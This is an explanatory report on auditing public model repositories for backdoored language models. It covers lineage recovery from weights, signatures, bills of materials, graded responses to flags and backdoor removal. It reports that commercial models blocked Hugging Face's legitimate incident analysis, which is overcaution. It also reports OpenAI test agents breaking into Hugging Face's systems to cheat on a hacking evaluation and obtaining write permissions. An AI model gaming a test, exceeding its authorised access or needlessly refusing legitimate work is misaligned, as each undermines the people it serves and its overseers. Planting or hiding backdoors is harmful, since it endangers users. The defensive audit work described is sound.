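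**Human review.** A reviewer tries to reproduce the trigger on the exact files and looks for an innocent explanation. The trigger may be a natural backdoor, or a fingerprint that the publisher planted to recognise its own model later. For example, a fingerprinted model might answer a secret phrase with a secret reply, so that its owner can identify an unauthorised copy. Such a trigger is deliberate and hidden, but its payload may be harmless.

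Language models could help reviewers sort the evidence. After the break-in, Hugging Face used them to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days such work usually takes. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests for containing real attack commands, so it used an open model on its own computers. Auditors who examine harmful model outputs could have their requests blocked too.

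The audit also needs to put a random sample of models through every stage, regardless of their scores, to find out what the quick tests miss. A random sample is also the only way to estimate how common backdoors are. If 3,000 randomly chosen models all passed a test that never missed a backdoor, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than one model in 1,000 had one. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 100,000 had one, the auditor would need to test 300,000 models.

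### Recovering a family tree from the weights

An auditor who knows how models are related can test a base model once and then concentrate on what changed in each derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a model as derived if it was made by training, quantizing or merging another model's weights, but not if it only shares the other model's architecture or code.

Publishers often don't say which model theirs was derived from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their ancestry. *modelDNA* (2026) describes the site's base-model field as optional, unverified and often empty.

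Horwitz and colleagues recover the missing relationships from the weights. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so closely related models have similar numbers. For two models u and v with L layers, the distance is

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖u_l − v_l‖,

where u_l and v_l are the weights in layer l. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the true tree.

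Models made with LoRA need a different measure. Merging a rank-16 adapter into a base model changes it by a matrix of rank at most 16. Two such models made separately from the same base can differ by a matrix of rank up to 32. The rank of the difference therefore shows whether one model was made from the other or both were made from the same base.

Distance does not show which model came first. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie very far from the average:

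k(u) = Σ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])².

Here w is a weight in a given layer, μ is that layer's average weight, E is the average over the layer, and the sum runs over the layers. Kurtosis tends to rise while a model learns from broad data and to fall while it specialises, so a parent should have a higher value than its ordinary fine-tunes. The auditor needs to know which kind of training took place, because the rule reverses for further training on broad data.

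The method then finds the tree with the lowest total weight. Each link's weight is the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if the link appears to point the wrong way based on kurtosis. Suppose A and B are 1.0 apart, B and C are 0.8 apart, and A and C are 1.5 apart. A has the highest kurtosis and C the lowest, and the penalty is 0.3. The tree A → B → C has a total weight of 1.8. Making B the parent of both others gives 2.1, because the link from B to A incurs the penalty, and making A the parent of both gives 2.5. The method therefore selects the first tree, in which B came from A, and C from B.

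Horwitz and colleagues built a collection of more than 500 models for testing. A whole repository is much harder to audit, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models. Qwen's 151,448 derivatives alone form about 11.5 billion pairs. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes the usual way to divide the work, which is to group models into families and then determine which models descended from which within each family.

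*modelDNA* builds a fingerprint of a model by reading only selected parts of its file. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads about 100 to 300 megabytes, or roughly 1% to 2% of a typical 14-gigabyte file. The positions are fixed in advance, so fingerprints of different models can be compared directly.

Some uploaders may want to hide where a model came from. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested a lineage score on models whose weights had been rearranged without changing their behaviour, and the score remained stable. It also distinguished fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from models that had only learned to imitate another model's outputs. But the score does not show which of two models descends from the other, and its creators recommend combining the results with release records and human review. They also warn that the method could expose relationships that anonymous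 developers expected to keep private.

If a model's weights are unavailable, as when people can use it only through an online service, an auditor may still be able to infer which model it was fine-tuned from by comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the same texts. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tests this approach on 25 family trees. The approach relies on the finding that a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's close fit to the parent's own training examples.

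### From one find to its relatives

When a reviewer confirms a backdoor in a medical fine-tune, the family tree shows which models to check next. If the trigger also works on the parent, the reviewer moves up the tree until the trigger stops working. The backdoor probably entered at the step after the last clean ancestor. The reviewer then tests every descendant of the first backdoored model, including those unrelated to medicine.

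These tests need little compute because the reviewer already knows the trigger and the payload. A hundred prompts with the trigger and a hundred without it would reveal a backdoor that works most of the time. Testing 1,000 descendants this way would take 200,000 prompts, while BAIT can need 640,000 checks for a single model.

The reviewer still has to test each descendant of a backdoored model, because the backdoor may not have survived. Further training weakened the backdoors in the Swedish traffic sign network and in several of the voice experiments. Automatically condemning every descendant would harm publishers whose models are clean.

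Merged models complicate the search because they have more than one parent. People often make them by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. *modelDNA* estimates these proportions by finding the mixture that best reproduces the merged model's fingerprint. If the 30% parent had a backdoor, the reviewer would know to test the merged model, although averaging might have weakened the backdoor.

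A repository could check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion from the original weights and comparing the result with the uploaded file. If they match, the copy contains nothing new, and the original's test results apply to it, apart from any effect of the rounding. If they differ, the file deserves a closer look, though the cause may be a different version of the conversion software. This proposed check could greatly reduce the work of auditing the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen's models.

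### What signatures and bills of materials prove

A publisher can sign a model by hashing its files and signing the hashes. A user then recalculates the hashes and checks them against the signature. If somebody has replaced the weights or the chat template, the check fails. Software for signing models already exists, but a signature helps only if users check it and know which key belongs to the publisher.

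A valid signature proves that whoever held the key approved these exact files. Khilar could sign the capitals model, and the model would still agree with wrong guesses after "Quartz ledger:". The signature would also be valid if an attacker had stolen the key, or if an honest publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Signing protects against a tampered mirror or a file swapped later, but not against a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it.

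A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it could name the base model, the datasets, the training code and the software versions, with a hash for each. If investigators discover 250 poisoned documents in a public dataset, they can use these lists to find the models trained on it. Without the lists, they would have to ask each publisher which datasets it used.

A publisher's list of a model's base model and training datasets does not show how the model behaves. A listed dataset may contain poison that nobody has noticed, and a dishonest publisher can leave a poisoned dataset off the list. An auditor can partly check the list by comparing the stated base model with the family tree inferred from the weights. Checking the datasets is much harder, because the weights do not contain a reliable record of every document used in training.

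### Did the July 2026 break-in alter any models?

There is no public evidence that the July 2026 break-in altered any model on Hugging Face. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on that test.

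Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and that it had checked its published software packages and found them clean. On 27 July it published a technical timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* cites that report as saying that customers' models were not affected and that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets.

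*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents did obtain write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its code or in any shipped software package, and no writes to its database from the machines it examined. These findings are reassuring, but they depend on the company's own records and on which machines it examined.

If publishers had signed their models before July, anyone could have checked afterwards whether the files still matched their signatures, without relying on Hugging Face's logs. For unsigned models, users who had kept an older copy could compare its hash with the current file's hash.

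### Testing specialist models

An audit that starts with the most downloaded models may never reach a dosing assistant used by a few hundred pharmacists. Microsoft says its malware scanning in Foundry, its platform for AI models, is for "high-visibility models". It looks for harmful code rather than learned backdoors, but auditors checking weights could easily adopt the same priorities.

A better ranking would multiply the number of uses by the harm one bad answer could do. Suppose 100,000 people a month use a model that writes photo captions, and 2,000 use one that suggests medicine doses. If a bad dose is 100 times as harmful as a bad caption, the dosing model should be audited first. The harm estimates would be rough, but ranking by downloads alone means treating every mistake as equally serious.

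People who know the field should write the test questions, such as a pharmacist who would think to ask about donepezil together with another drug. Reading the answers to 300 such questions would take ten hours at two minutes each. That is practical for a model that might affect patients, but not for millions of models.

Testing in other languages requires fluent speakers to write the prompts and judge the answers. The prompts should cover several tasks, because the *BadLingual* backdoors worked much better on some than on others. Even if the payload appeared on only 5% of prompts in the trigger language, 60 prompts would give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

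The auditor can put the same questions to the specialist model and its base model. Many answers will differ, because changing the answers is the purpose of fine-tuning. It is more informative to compare matched questions that differ in only one detail, such as the name of a drug or the group a patient belongs to. Let s₁ and s₀ be the specialist model's error rates with and without that detail, and b₁ and b₀ the base model's. The unexplained change is

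(s₁ − s₀) − (b₁ − b₀).

In an invented example, the specialist model is wrong on 20% of questions about donepezil and 8% of questions about similar drugs, while the base model is wrong on 10% and 9%. The gap between donepezil and the similar drugs is therefore 12 percentage points in the specialist model and 1 in the base model, which leaves an unexplained change of 11 points. With 300 questions of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce such a large change. An attack could cause it, but so could a handful of errors about donepezil in honest training data, so a reviewer would have to investigate further.

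If the base model has the same backdoor, its effects cancel out, so neither comparing the models' outputs nor subtracting their weights will reveal it. The auditor can reduce this risk by adding a model from an unrelated family to the comparison. For an AI agent, the comparison should also cover tool calls, since the Back-Reveal agent's answers look normal while it leaks data.

Specialists should keep at least some of their questions private. An attacker who had the whole set could train the model to answer those questions correctly and misbehave on others.

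### Who would pay, and who would receive reports?

Different organisations currently pay for different parts of this work. Hugging Face runs file scanners, IARPA funded the TrojAI competitions, and universities and companies have developed most of the newer detectors. None of these efforts continuously audits the learned behaviour of models across a public repository.

It makes sense for the repository to pay for the inventory, the file checks and cheap screening, since it already stores the files and can test each one on arrival. It has less reason to pay for a detailed medical review of a model with 200 downloads. A hospital or health agency that plans to use the model has more reason to pay, and several could share the cost and the results. Charging everyone who uploads a model would also raise money, but it would discourage hobbyists and do little to deter an attacker with a budget.

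Public funding makes the most sense where users have little money and mistakes are serious, as with health models in languages with few speakers. Governments could also pay for the random sample, since no single company would gain much from knowing how common backdoors are.

Hugging Face already asks people to email its security team about any security concern, and Microsoft gives an address for reporting potentially poisoned models. But a user who gets one strange answer may not realise it is a security matter. A repository could add a reporting button to each model's page and ask for the prompt, the answer, the settings and the file's hash.

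Reports about a derivative model should reach more than one party. For a quantized copy, the repository could notify both the person who converted it and the original developer. It should also group reports about copies of the same model, because three similar complaints may reveal a pattern that no single publisher would see. The repository should not rely on publishers to investigate their own models, because some may be attackers.

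### What should happen after a flag?

*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, worse than a missed relationship. The same concern applies to backdoor detectors. In the opening example, putting a public warning on every flagged model would wrongly accuse the publishers of 69,000 clean models.

The response should therefore depend on the evidence:

- After a single automatic flag, the repository runs another test and tells nobody outside the audit.
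- If several different tests agree, it asks the publisher about the training data and base model. If the possible harm is serious, it also pauses new downloads while a person investigates.
- Once a reviewer has reproduced a harmful trigger, the repository quarantines the model, warns its users and tests its relatives.

Hugging Face already removes repositories with confirmed malware, as it did after the fake Privacy Filter and the altered chat templates. The graded response for learned backdoors is a proposal. Quarantine would block ordinary downloads but preserve the files for investigators. Deleting them immediately would make it harder for others to confirm the finding or compare the model with later copies.

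A repository can notify only the downloaders it can identify, so anyone who downloaded the model anonymously or received it from a colleague will need a public notice. The notice should include the hashes of the affected files, because people may have renamed their copies. It should also explain what the payload does, so that users can decide whether to recheck past diagnoses, review code or change passwords.

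Whether to publish the trigger is a harder decision. Users need it to test their own derivatives, but publishing it would also let other people exploit copies still running. The repository could first give it to the publishers of related models, then make it public after they have had time to respond. If the trigger is something ordinary users type, such as the name of a drug, they may activate the backdoor by accident, so an early warning is more urgent.

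Researchers are also developing ways to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) add their own backdoor to the suspicious model, then train the model to respond normally to that backdoor's trigger. They hope this will disable the unknown backdoor too.

The idea depends on different backdoors working in similar ways inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's activations. For backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, the changes from two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. The similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was an inserted word and the other was a style or a sentence structure. The changes may be similar partly because the backdoors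 produce similar outputs.

The method reportedly greatly reduced the attack success rate while preserving the model's usefulness. But it relies on the defender knowing what the backdoor is meant to do, so it is better suited to use after a reviewer has identified the payload than to cleaning every upload.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a similar approach reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%, with accuracy and usefulness within 0.5% of the original model. That would be a large improvement, but about one triggered input in 23 would still produce the payload. If 10,000 carers each asked a repaired agent about donepezil once, the agent would leak data from about 440 of them.

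A repository should test a repaired model again before releasing it from quarantine. If a hundred prompts with the trigger produce no payload, the backdoor's true success rate could still be as high as 3%. For a fine-tune, retraining from a clean base model without the poisoned data is often safer than repairing it. Both methods produce a new model with new hashes, and people who keep using the old file will still have the backdoor.
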